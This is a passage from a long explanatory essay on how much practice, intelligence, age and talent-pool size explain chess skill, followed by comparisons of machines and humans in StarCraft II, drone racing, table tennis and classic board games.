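At that rate, hours of study alone can't plausibly explain the strength of the very best players. The average peak rating in the sample was 2087. Extending the line to Judit's peak of 2735 gives about 350,000 hours of study, or 120 years at eight hours a day. This estimate is unreliable because the line runs beyond the data and errors in remembered hours make it too flat. Even so, top players must gain more from each hour than the average player does, whether through better practice, an earlier start or greater ability.

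In a survey of Argentine players published in 2007, Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found large differences in how much practice players needed to become masters. According to Voosen, one player took 3,000 hours to reach master level and another took 23,000. At three hours a day, the first would need less than three years and the second 21. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

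If the figures are even roughly right, hours of practice are a poor guide to when, or whether, a person will become a master. Even the fastest player needed thousands of hours, so the figures don't show that anyone can become a master without practice.

### What it means to explain a third of the variance

In 2014 Hambrick and colleagues pooled earlier chess studies and calculated that deliberate practice explained 34 per cent of the variance in skill. Variance is the average squared distance of the players' ratings from the mean, and it measures how widely the ratings are spread.

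| Hours of practice | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1700, 1900, 1900, 2100 | 1900 |
| 8,000 | 1900, 2100, 2100, 2300 | 2100 |

If we know nothing about practice, our best guess for every player is the overall average of 2000, and the average squared error is 30,000. If we know each player's hours of practice, we can guess 1900 for the first group and 2100 for the second, and the average squared error falls to 20,000. Practice therefore explains a third of the variance.

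The players who practised more are a substantial 200 points stronger on average. But one player with 2,000 hours of practice is rated 2100, higher than another with 8,000. Knowing the hours also improves our guesses less than "a third" suggests, because the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls only from 173 points to 141.

The percentage is the share of the differences in skill between players that practice explains, so it depends on who is in the sample. It doesn't mean that a third of any player's skill comes from practice. If all eight players had practised for 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, however much each had learned from it.

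The 34 per cent figure includes a correction for measurement error. People remember their hours of practice imprecisely, and these random errors make the link between practice and skill look weaker than it is. The correction divides the observed share of variance by the reliabilities of the two measures. If practice appeared to explain 25 per cent of the variance, and the reliabilities were 0.8 for hours and 0.9 for ratings, the corrected share would be 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.9), or about 35 per cent.

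Macnamara and colleagues, also in 2014, put the share at 26 per cent for games in general, 21 per cent for music, 18 per cent for sports, 4 per cent for education and below 1 per cent for other professions.

### Disputes over definition and memory

Ericsson disputed the methods behind these estimates. One difficulty is that Macnamara and colleagues counted activities they could interpret as deliberate practice, a broader category than exercises a teacher designs for one student. Ericsson argues in a later chapter that types of experience differ in their effects, and that routine performance may bring no further improvement. If researchers add unhelpful hours to helpful ones, practice will seem less important than it is. Defenders of the theory have also called for researchers to measure the quality of practice, including concentration and problem solving, as well as its duration.

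The critics have a good answer for chess. Charness and colleagues modelled their questions on Ericsson's interviews with musicians, and in 2005 Ericsson called their results the most compelling and detailed evidence for his view of chess. Burgoyne and colleagues found in the same data that serious study accounted for less than half of the variance in peak rating. Asking for better measures of practice quality is reasonable, but if researchers count only the practice that turns out to have worked, no result could contradict the theory.

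Players may misremember how much they practised, which is a problem for both sides because the statistical correction deals with random errors but not systematic ones. Strong players may assume that they must have practised a great deal, which would make practice look more important than it was. Others may credit their talent and underestimate their hours. Burgoyne and colleagues say it is unclear whether the overall bias exaggerates or understates the importance of practice.

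### Starting early and having a coach

Burgoyne and colleagues also combined the kinds of experience into two factors. The first, serious chess activity, covers study, tournaments and the number of chess books a player owns. The second covers private and group lessons. The table shows how much the predicted peak rating changes when each factor rises by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) and the others are held constant.

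| Factor | Change in predicted peak rating |
|---|---|
| Serious chess activity | +166 |
| Lessons | +51 |
| Starting serious chess 8.6 years later | −40 |

Together these factors explain 63 per cent of the variance. This is higher than 34 per cent partly because the factors include much more than deliberate practice. The number of books is also an awkward measure, since being strong may lead players to buy more books.

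Forty points is a small disadvantage for starting almost nine years later, but early starters also have more time to practise, and the table leaves that advantage out. Gobet and Campitelli found a much larger overall difference. About one in four players who took up serious chess before the age of 13 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. An early start remained an advantage in their data, too, after they allowed for total practice.

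One possible reason is that children's brains adapt more easily. Another is that children who start early often have parents who play, and the survey of lessons didn't count what they learned at home. Burgoyne and colleagues consider both explanations and call for more research before concluding that chess has a sensitive period like the one proposed for language. Among players aged 44 or over, starting age had no statistically reliable effect.

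The results for coaching are less favourable to Ericsson's theory. If a teacher makes practice more effective, each hour of study should add more to the ratings of players who have had lessons. Burgoyne and colleagues found that players with more lessons tended to be stronger, but found no sign that they gained more from each hour of study. The survey didn't measure how good the teachers were, so the result is weak evidence about world-class coaches.

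### When success leads to practice

Practice makes people better, but being good at something also makes them practise more. Susan Polgár won a city tournament for girls under ten when she was five, and she described a circle in which work brought results and results made her want to work. Her father tried to create this circle by giving his daughters frequent successes.

Surveys can exaggerate the benefit of practice if early success encourages players to practise more. Suppose two beginners each study for 500 hours, after which one is rated 1600 and the other 1200. The first is encouraged and reaches a total of 5,000 hours, while the second gives up. Even if the extra hours added nothing, a later survey would show that the stronger player had practised ten times as much.

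Ericsson and colleagues accept that parents who think a child is talented pay for teachers and encourage practice. But they argue that these parents are mostly noticing interest and a small lead over other local children, not an innate advantage. Critics reply that some children may learn faster, perhaps because of general intelligence, and keep practising because they do. Twin studies have also found that heredity affects how much people practise music, so the amount of practice doesn't depend only on upbringing.

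A Dutch study from 2007 compared young players who stayed in a national training programme with those who dropped out. It found that serious study helped both groups about equally. But everyone selected for the programme was already among the best for their age, so the study couldn't show what happens to children who struggle from the start.

A better test would assign training to children before anyone knew how good they were. In the 1990s László Polgár came close to trying this with adopted children, and a Dutch benefactor was ready to pay. The plan fell through, and his wife, Klara, did not want to raise any more children. The experiment would have separated the effect of his methods from that of his genes, but without a comparison group many questions would have remained.

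## Intelligence, aptitude and age in chess

Without an experiment like the one Polgár planned, researchers can still compare players' intelligence test scores with their chess results. In 2007, Ericsson and two co-authors wrote that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in chess.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.25 with each of four broad abilities: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. The average correlation was 0.24.

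A correlation of 0.24 means that ability explains about 6 per cent of the variance in chess skill (0.24 squared), compared with roughly a third for practice. A person who scores one standard deviation higher on the tests (15 IQ points) will on average be 0.24 standard deviations better at chess. If ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, that is a lead of 48 points and an expected score of 0.57 per game.

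*Does Far Transfer Exist?* puts chess players half a standard deviation above non-players in cognitive ability. Chess did not necessarily cause this difference. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* notes that people with higher cognitive ability may be more likely to take up the game and do well at it.

Chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19) or visuospatial ability (0.13). The low visuospatial figure is surprising, because chess players have to imagine positions.

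### Why the link fades among strong players

The correlation for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, varied a good deal between groups.

| Group | Correlation with chess skill | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Young players | 0.32 | 10% |
| Adults | 0.11 | 1% |
| Players without a ranking | 0.32 | 10% |
| Ranked players | 0.14 | 2% |

This pattern fits Ericsson's view that acquired skills gradually take over from general ability. But a correlation also shrinks when researchers study only strong players, even if ability helps each of them as much as it helps a beginner. If r is the correlation among all players, and u is the spread of ratings in the chosen group divided by the spread among all players, the correlation within the group is

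r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the true correlation between IQ and chess skill is 0.24 among all players, it would fall to 0.10 among the best tenth, assuming skill follows a bell curve. The correlation falls because the ratings of the best tenth are only 0.41 times as spread out as everyone's. These players would still average about six IQ points more than players overall. Intelligence would therefore help players reach the top tenth, even though it only weakly predicts who is best within that group.

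The same formula can be used in reverse, to correct the correlation of 0.14 among ranked players for their narrow range of ratings. In the studies that Burgoyne and colleagues combined, the ratings of ranked players had an average standard deviation of 148. If the figure for all players is 200, the correlation rises to 0.19. However, in *Age and skill in chess*, Blanch and Martínez give a standard deviation of 292 for 223 players at a Dutch open tournament in 1998. With that figure, the correlation rises to 0.27, close to the 0.32 for unranked players. The narrow range of ratings could therefore explain anything from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters of the difference between the correlations for ranked and unranked players.

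The comparison also can't separate age from strength, because all the adults were ranked and most of the young players weren't. And it uses two measures of skill, ratings for the ranked players and a chess test for nearly all the unranked ones.

### Fifty-seven children in Oxfordshire

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2006), in *Does chess need intelligence?*, measured both intelligence and practice in the same players, which earlier studies had generally not done. They studied 57 children from school chess clubs who had played for about four years. The children took four parts of a standard intelligence test and a 55-question chess test, and kept diaries of their chess for about half a year.

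Scores on the chess test correlated at 0.55 with IQ and 0.90 with practice, measured as the logarithm of hours spent on chess. Age and sex explained 43 per cent of the variance in the scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57 per cent, and adding practice raised it to 86. With everything included, IQ still helped to predict the scores, but practice had more than four times its weight. Most of this practice was ordinary play at the club. A correlation of 0.90 is very high, and probably reflects some children playing more because they were good.

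Twenty-three of the children, all boys, competed regularly in tournaments. Their average IQ was 133, against 114 for the others. The averages that Bilalić and colleagues give imply that a typical boy in this group had spent about 630 hours on chess, and a typical child outside it about 80. Within the group, though, boys with higher IQs tended to have lower ratings (a correlation of −0.51).

The brighter boys had also practised less (a correlation of −0.44). Once the researchers allowed for practice, IQ no longer had a reliable effect in either direction. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that less intelligent boys had to work harder to reach the same level. But the way children become tournament players could produce this pattern by itself. A child can get there through ability or through long hours, so among tournament players, those with less of one will tend to have more of the other, even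 if the two are unrelated among children in general.

The correlation of −0.51 is imprecise, since with 23 boys the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.75 to −0.14. The result also depended on the measure of chess skill, because the boys' IQs had no reliable link with their scores on the chess test. I would not conclude from this study that intelligence is a handicap for strong young players, but it does show that IQ is a poor guide to who is best in a group like this.

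### Whether abler players gain more from practice

Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, followed chess players throughout their careers and found that more intelligent players benefited more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age. Their lead therefore grew with practice, whereas it would have stayed the same if the effects of ability and practice simply added up.

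The relevant ability was mainly numerical. Roland Grabner, one of the study's senior researchers, told the University of Graz that numerically gifted players seem best able to calculate different moves, and that they keep this advantage in old age. He added that numerical ability does not replace practice.

The statistician Bruno Wiesend disputes the result in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022). He notes that the study covered the ratings of 90 Austrian players from 1994 to 2016, but that the players took an intelligence test only once, in 2003 or 2004. They had volunteered in return for information about their own intelligence, which may have attracted an unusual mix of people. The researchers measured practice by the number of tournament games per year, which leaves out study at home.

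Wiesend's main objection is that the model treated each player's ratings, about 20 per player, as if they came from unrelated people. It could therefore mistake a difference between players for an effect of practice. He applied the same model to 90 German players and found that those who played 60 games a year were much stronger than those who played 20. When he fitted a separate curve to each player, extra games made a moderate difference in youth and none in adulthood. On this reading, being strong leads players to enter more tournaments.

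This is a serious criticism of the claim about practice, but it doesn't test whether more intelligent players gain more from practice, because the German data contain no IQ scores. The journal *PNAS*, which had published the study, declined to publish Wiesend's critique, and its reviewers found no clear sign of misconduct. It is plausible that ability and practice reinforce each other, but one small sample of volunteers is weak evidence that they do.

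### Prodigies and adult champions

The best juniors are probably the most likely future champions, as expected if talented children learn faster, but most champions could still come from outside this group. Suppose that strength at 12 and strength at 30 both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8, which is very high for measurements 18 years apart. Only about a quarter of the children in the top 0.1% would then be in the top 0.1% as adults. Their chances of reaching that level would be more than 250 times those of an average child, but about three-quarters of the adults who reached it would not have been in the top 0.1% at 12.

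In *Playing off the curve*, Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues (2014) analysed 1,383 chess players who began competing young and continued for at least ten years. *Psychological perspectives on expertise* reports that exponential curves fitted their improvement better than power curves, the main alternative. On an exponential curve, a player closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a personal ceiling each year.

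Two invented players who both start at 1000 show why early results can mislead.

| | Ceiling | Gap closed per year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast starter | 2000 | 30% | 1510 | 1972 |
| Slow starter | 2600 | 12% | 1361 | 2154 |

A coach who compared them after two years would pick the wrong one. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up within ten years, many of whom were probably children who had stopped improving.

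An early start and hard work may not be enough to explain Magnus Carlsen's strength at chess. *Psychological perspectives on expertise* describes an argument by Gobet and Ereku that the amount of deliberate practice cannot account for his level. Talent may be part of the explanation, but so may better coaching or more productive study.

### How much heredity could explain

Much of the case for inherited chess talent is indirect. Intelligence correlates with chess skill and is substantially heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for a large share of the differences in test scores within a population. But if test scores explain 6 per cent of the variance in chess skill, genes that act through the tested abilities can't explain much more than that, even if those abilities are entirely inherited. For young players the limit is about 10 per cent. Correcting for measurement error and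 the narrow range of ratings would raise both numbers somewhat.

Genes could also affect chess skill through other traits, such as persistence or a specific aptitude that intelligence tests miss. Family histories can't show whether they do. In 1869 Francis Galton found that 36 per cent of the sons of 300 very distinguished men became eminent themselves, compared with 9.5 per cent of their grandsons. He took this as proof of natural ability, but famous fathers also pass on money and contacts.

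Even if chess skill were highly heritable, that would not limit how good players could become. Heritability describes differences between people under the conditions they live in. If everyone gained 300 rating points from a better way of training, heritability could stay exactly the same.

### What declines after 35

Age offers better evidence of a biological limit, because researchers can follow the same person as the brain ages and knowledge accumulates. In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) measured how accuracy changes with age in the more than 24,000 professional games they had graded with an engine. Players improve sharply until their early twenties, peak at around 35 and begin to decline after 45, according to the World Economic Forum's summary, *This study of 1.6 million chess moves* (2020).

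The true decline is probably steeper, because the older players in the data are the ones whose play has held up best. In LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020), Sunde says that professionals stop entering tournaments once they are no longer competitive, an effect he expects from about the age of 50.

A 60-year-old grandmaster has decades more experience than he had at 35, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain weaker play, although some of his opening knowledge may be out of date. Other explanations include less study, less ambition and less stamina for a long game. *The age-performance relationship in the general population* describes how individual careers in athletics, swimming, cycling and tennis rise and fall in a similar way to chess careers.

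Blanch and Martínez's data suggest that older chess players do worse partly because they are slower. The players at the Dutch open, who were between 11 and 78 years old, had up to 30 seconds to find the best move in each of a series of positions. Blanch and Martínez scored the answers in two ways, by counting the correct ones and by giving each correct one a point for every second left. Older players did worse on both scores, but age was more strongly linked to the one that rewarded speed. In a quiz on chess knowledge, age was linked about equally to both scores.

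We would expect this if ageing slows calculation more than it erodes knowledge. The quiz also makes it less likely that older players were merely slower at using a computer. But the study compared people of different ages at a single point in time, so the older players may also have differed from the younger ones in training.

Biology does not fix the age at which chess players peak. Strittmatter and colleagues found that as play improved from one generation to the next, the whole curve of performance by age moved towards younger ages, perhaps because digital tools let young players gain experience faster. The eventual decline is harder to explain by training. Whatever players lose with age must have helped them at 35, so even at their peak they were probably playing close to a limit on how fast they could think.

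Experts may decline more after their peak than weaker players do, roughly in proportion to their earlier gains, but then stabilise in later years, according to *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*. Wiesend criticises the cubic curves behind this finding, which can level off in old age because of their mathematical shape.

### How much a larger pool would help

Most people never play serious chess, so someone with more aptitude than Carlsen may never have learned the moves. If skill follows a bell curve, we can calculate how much stronger the best player would be if more people played.

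| Players | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Rating gain over a pool a tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.86 | About 95 |
| 10 million | 5.30 | About 90 |
| 100 million | 5.71 | About 80 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | About 75 |

Having ten times as many players therefore raises the expected best rating by about 0.4 standard deviations. The last column uses 200 rating points per standard deviation, but with the 292 from the Dutch open, the increase would be about 117 points.

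Better selection has a similarly modest effect. If there were ten million children and enough coaches to train 100,000 of them, the best of a randomly chosen 100,000 should end up 4.38 standard deviations above average. If we could identify the 100,000 with the most potential, the best would be at 5.30, about 180 points higher. Selecting children with an intelligence test that correlates with chess skill at 0.24 would produce a little over half of that improvement. These estimates assume that training adds the same amount to everyone's strength. If abler children gain more from training, selection has a larger effect.

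The weak point is the bell curve, which nobody has checked this far from the average, and curves based on two different sets of figures both fail to describe the top of the game. Bilalić and colleagues give rated players an average of 1500 points and a standard deviation of 200. On those figures, one player in about 28 billion would reach Carlsen's current rating of 2804, and there are about eight billion people alive. Players at the Dutch open had an average rating of 1867 and a standard deviation of 292, which would make one player in 1,500 as strong as Carlsen.

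The real distribution may well have a longer upper tail, for instance because talent, early success and good coaching multiply one another's effects. Extra players would then make more difference than the table indicates. They would make less difference if the people best suited to chess already tend to take it up. A larger pool would also bring more coaches and stronger rivals, which the calculation leaves out.

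Research on the difference between men's and women's chess ratings shows how hard it is to test such calculations. Wiesend criticises a 2009 study by Bilalić and three co-authors that attributed 96 per cent of the rating gap between the best men and women to the larger number of male players. He argues that they assumed what they set out to prove and used a poor approximation for the expected ratings.

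### Differences between people and the distance to a machine

By the rough conversion in an earlier section, Stockfish is rated nearly 700 points above Carlsen. If each tenfold increase in the number of players raised the best human's rating by 80 points, people would need almost nine such increases to catch up, or several hundred million times as many players. Even that would not be enough, because the gain shrinks with each increase.

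The standard deviation of human skill measures how much people differ from one another, so it is the wrong unit for the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish. If everyone played exactly as well as Carlsen, the standard deviation would be zero, but the gap would be the same size.

A capacity that hardly varies between people explains little of the difference in their chess skill, just as equal hours of practice would. Chase and Simon thought everyone could hold about five chunks in short-term memory. If everyone's capacity were exactly the same, it would have no correlation with chess skill, but a player who could hold 5,000 chunks might be unbeatable. Similarly, visuospatial ability has almost no correlation with skill among ranked players (0.05), yet players choose worse moves when a second task occupies their visual and spatial memory.

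The correlation of 0.24 between processing speed and chess skill comes from people whose speeds all lie within a narrow range, so it doesn't mean that speed matters little in chess. Stockfish examines positions hundreds of thousands of times faster than a grandmaster, and comparisons between people can't show how much a difference that large affects play.

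## StarCraft and drone racing, where reaction speed counts

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but the situation in a real-time video game, a drone race or a table tennis rally keeps changing, so a good decision can come too late. A machine can have an advantage just by responding sooner, even if it decides no better than a person.

People take about a fifth to a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on, and longer if they must choose between several responses. That time covers seeing the light, choosing what to do and moving the finger. People can make up for much of the delay by predicting what will happen next, but not when something surprises them. Their hands also limit how many actions they can take each second.

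### Hundreds of actions a minute

StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Both players act at the same time, and each sees only the areas near their own units. The 2017 research paper *StarCraft II* gives a range of 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM) for most players, with professionals often going above 500 in short bursts.

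StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps per second, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), so a program that acted once per step would make 1,344 actions per minute. Some programs make tens of thousands by giving each unit its own orders.

Speed can win a StarCraft battle by itself, because a smaller army can beat a larger one if its player controls each unit better, but it had not been enough to win whole games against strong opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that no StarCraft program had beaten a professional before DeepMind's AlphaStar, although the best ones acted at superhuman rates or saw the whole map at once. Speed matters most when the two sides are about equal in strategy.

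### AlphaStar's first matches

AlphaStar learned by imitating human games and then playing against many versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. TLO was not playing his usual race (one of the game's three factions), but MaNa was, and he was among the ten strongest players of that race.

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's results in January 2019, it argued that the program had won through better decisions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, its human opponents, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. But the human averages include many actions that achieve nothing. DeepMind later added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that, in short bursts, AlphaStar sometimes made effective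 actions faster than either man.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined those bursts of rapid actions in recordings of the games. In the second game, MaNa's five-second peak was 615 actions per minute, compared with AlphaStar's 495. MaNa reached his peak early on by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle. Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's combat peaks with those in 15 games between professionals.

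| Five-second peak in combat | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, usual range | 200–350 |
| Lowest peak for a winning professional | 215 |
| Highest rate he thought professionals might clearly reach | 400–450 |
| AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 |

At 500 actions per minute, AlphaStar made about 42 actions in five seconds without a misplaced click. Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat and says he is not an expert on the game, so the human range is approximate. The difference is still large enough to support his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the matches and probably decided them.

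AlphaStar also saw everything its units could see across the whole map, whereas a person has to move a camera from place to place. During the January announcement, MaNa beat a new version that had to move a camera too. This suggests that the wider view had helped the earlier versions, but one game isn't enough to rule out other causes. The new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that had beaten him, and MaNa found a tactic it couldn't handle.

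### Limits on actions and vision

For its next test, DeepMind agreed on tighter limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar now had to use the game's camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. That is 264 per minute, well within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat, although the game counts actions differently.

AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also decided in advance when to look again, on average after 370 milliseconds. If every wait were that long, a surprise would go unnoticed for an average of 185 milliseconds, and AlphaStar would respond after about 295. Because the waits varied, its average response time was longer than that, so it probably reacted to surprises no faster than a person.

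In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's European server against people who had agreed to take part. It was rated 6,275 with its best race and 5,835 with its worst, above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players. Averaged over the three races, it was in the top 0.15 per cent, so about 135 players on that server could still have been better.

TLO's rating was 6,334. The limited version of AlphaStar would have beaten him in 46 per cent of games with its best race and 19 per cent with its worst, according to the formula that Vinyals and colleagues used. It was therefore very strong but not superhuman.

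In smaller training runs on one map, versions of the program with a tighter limit on action rate were much weaker, but versions with a looser limit were also weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions spent their training refining battle tactics instead of learning varied strategies. Even for a machine, then, extra speed may not have made up for poorer planning.

AlphaStar still had some advantages: it received a list of units with exact data, including details that people must remember or infer, and never had to recognise anything on a screen. TLO, who advised the team and is one of the paper's authors, called its control precise but not superhuman. He noticed that, with the camera, it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once.

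AlphaStar's judgement was also uneven. Korzekwa describes games in which players who believed they were facing AlphaStar saw it block itself in with its own buildings or stick with a failing plan. The ladder test didn't measure how it would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for such faults.

It is unclear whether any program has since beaten the best StarCraft II professionals under agreed limits. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and *Learning to Play* (2026) still use AlphaStar as their main example for the game. This may mean that nobody has published a more important result, but surveys can miss recent matches.

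### Swift against champion pilots

Drone pilots steer by live video from a camera on the aircraft. In June 2022, a drone called Swift raced champions including Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper in a hangar near Zurich. The course measured 25 by 25 metres and had seven gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the system.

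Swift used only its onboard sensors. According to the University of Zurich, one neural network found the gates in the camera images. The drone combined their positions with readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, to estimate where it was and how fast it was moving. A pilot on the ground can't feel the drone accelerate, so they have to judge its motion from the video.

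Swift won 15 of 25 races, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*. If Swift and its human opponents were equally good, it would still win at least 15 about one time in five, so the wins alone are weak evidence that it was better. Its fastest lap, half a second faster than any person's, is stronger evidence.

The Decoder's *AI drone soars to victory in races against human champions* credits Swift with faster reactions, faster cornering and planning further ahead. But Swift was also more vulnerable to collisions and to changes in its surroundings. The Japanese agency NEDO reports that Swift couldn't cope when the lighting was too bright, while human pilots adapted better. In a commentary summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the engineer Guido de Croon lists wind, less clearly marked gates and other drones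 as further problems to solve.

### The Abu Dhabi race

The equipment was more equal at a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers designed one drone, with a single forward-facing camera, for both the AI teams and the human pilots. A team from TU Delft in the Netherlands beat 13 other AI teams and then won a knockout contest against human finalists. Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* gives the Delft drone's top speed as 95.8 km/h.

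At 95 km/h, a drone travels 5.3 metres in a fifth of a second. A pilot who waited to see an error before correcting it would already be well off course, so pilots have to anticipate. They can do this for a familiar turn, because they have learned from practice when to start it, but they react late to a sudden wobble.

*Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, by MRS, one of the competing groups, says the teams also received track maps and training data in advance. The race therefore tested how well a drone could locate itself and follow a fast line more than whether it could navigate an unknown track.

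Accounts of the drone's human opponents differ slightly. MAVLab, the winning team, reports in *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* that its drone beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League, while UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* mentions one leading pilot. Either way, a short knockout shows that the drone could beat top pilots on that track, but not how often it would.

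### A robot at the table tennis table

In table tennis, a machine also needs a body that can keep up with its decisions. A ball hit at 15 metres a second crosses the table in about 0.18 seconds, less than an ordinary human reaction time. Human players therefore have to read the opponent's stroke and start moving before they can react to the ball's flight.

Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace has an eight-jointed arm and nine cameras around the table. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that in April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives Ace's results against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

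| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's no. 5 | 100% |
| Kihara | Women's no. 13 | 100% |
| Shiomi | Women's no. 32 | 75%, then 100% |
| Nagao | Women's no. 195 | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's no. 99 | 33% |
| Okano | Men's no. 179 | 100% |
| Igarashi | Men's no. 211 | 50% |
| Ono | Men's no. 296 | 0% |

Ace could clearly beat strong professionals, but its record against men was mixed. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought it could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men. Its results against men suggest that the second estimate may be too high. External umpires were present only for the matches against Kihara, Ryuzaki, Igarashi and Hirano. The professionals were new to the robot, which probably helped it, though Shiomi did no better in her second session three weeks later.

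Since 2025, Sony AI has cut the time its robot Ace needs to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, but a ball moving at 15 metres a second travels only about two centimetres in the time saved. Getting the arm into position takes far longer. The team also fitted stronger motors, removed more than four kilograms from the robot, and changed its training to reward it for anticipating the ball and moving early. Although Ace detects the ball almost instantly, it needed to plan ahead, as people do, because its body takes time to move.

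Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but can't match their heaviest spin. Hirano said it made no mistakes in a steady rally. It also moved early and then stopped before hitting, which made its shots hard to predict. She usually tries to exploit an opponent's emotions, but Ace showed none.

### Which handicaps make a contest fair

The right handicap for a machine depends on what we want to learn. Fast reactions are a real advantage in a job such as flying a drone round a course, so there is no reason to remove them when testing whether a machine can do that job. But they make it harder to tell whether the machine makes better decisions than a person, as does any difference in what the two sides can see. Korzekwa is mainly interested in decisions, since we already know that computers are fast.

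Speed is hard to separate from decision-making, though. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that people can click fast enough to control single units but can't work out quickly enough where to click. On this view, AlphaStar would have made many of the same "inhuman" moves with human hands, just as an engine in blitz chess would win even if it had to move the pieces at human speed.

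Korzekwa's figures partly support this. Professionals reach 600 actions per minute on routine commands but usually only 200 to 350 in battle, so their fingers can move faster than they do in a fight. But the routine bursts often come from holding down one key, while hitting small moving targets takes accurate hand movements. A limit on actions therefore takes away a machine advantage that has nothing to do with judgement, but it also takes away some of the machine's ability to make many good small decisions quickly.

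A proposed match in League of Legends, a team battle game, would limit the AI more strictly than AlphaStar was limited. In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the team T1 and its star Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok to play his company's model Grok 5. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reports that Grok would watch a monitor through a camera, see no better than a person with normal eyesight, and react and click no faster than a professional. The match had no date as of April 2026.

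Having to use the screen is itself a substantial handicap. 飯田 (2026), in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に*, describes a video of Faker switching his view 20 times in seven seconds, or once every 0.35 seconds. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reports Faker as saying that a match would be meaningless if the AI could dodge every attack instantly, and that judgement would decide the match if reaction speeds were equal.

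A program limited to human reaction speed could still think faster than a person. If it must wait a quarter of a second before acting, it can use that time to compare far more options than a person could. Removing that advantage would mean limiting its computation, as in the tests of chess engines with little search, but it is unclear how much computation corresponds to a quarter of a second of human thought.

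## How machines passed the best players, game by game

AlphaStar did not pass the best StarCraft players when limited to roughly human speed. Machines have passed the best people at draughts, chess, Go, poker and Stratego, where reaction time hardly matters.

| Game | Beginner or amateur level | Level with the best people | Clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956–1961 | 1994 | 2007 |
| Chess | About 1957 | 1997 | 2005–2006 |
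| Go | Before 1987 | 2016 | 2017 |
| Poker (no-limit Texas hold'em) | – | 2017 | 2017 with two players, 2019 with six |
| Stratego | Before 2022 | 2022 (disputed) | 2025 |

Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television in 1956, and in 1962 it beat a man who later became champion of Connecticut. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives this history and warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. In 1994 a program called Chinook drew six games in a row with Marion Tinsley, by far the strongest player in the world. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook took the title without winning the match.

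In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team in Canada worked out a way of playing draughts that never loses. Geller (2007), in *Checkmate for checkers*, calls the team's program unbeatable. Two perfect players will always draw. Against a weaker opponent, a program that can't lose may still miss chances to win.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe how they built the machine. Thirty processors distributed positions to 480 chips designed only for chess, each able to search at least two million positions per second. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions per second. In three minutes it could follow every line for about 12 plies, and it followed forcing lines further.

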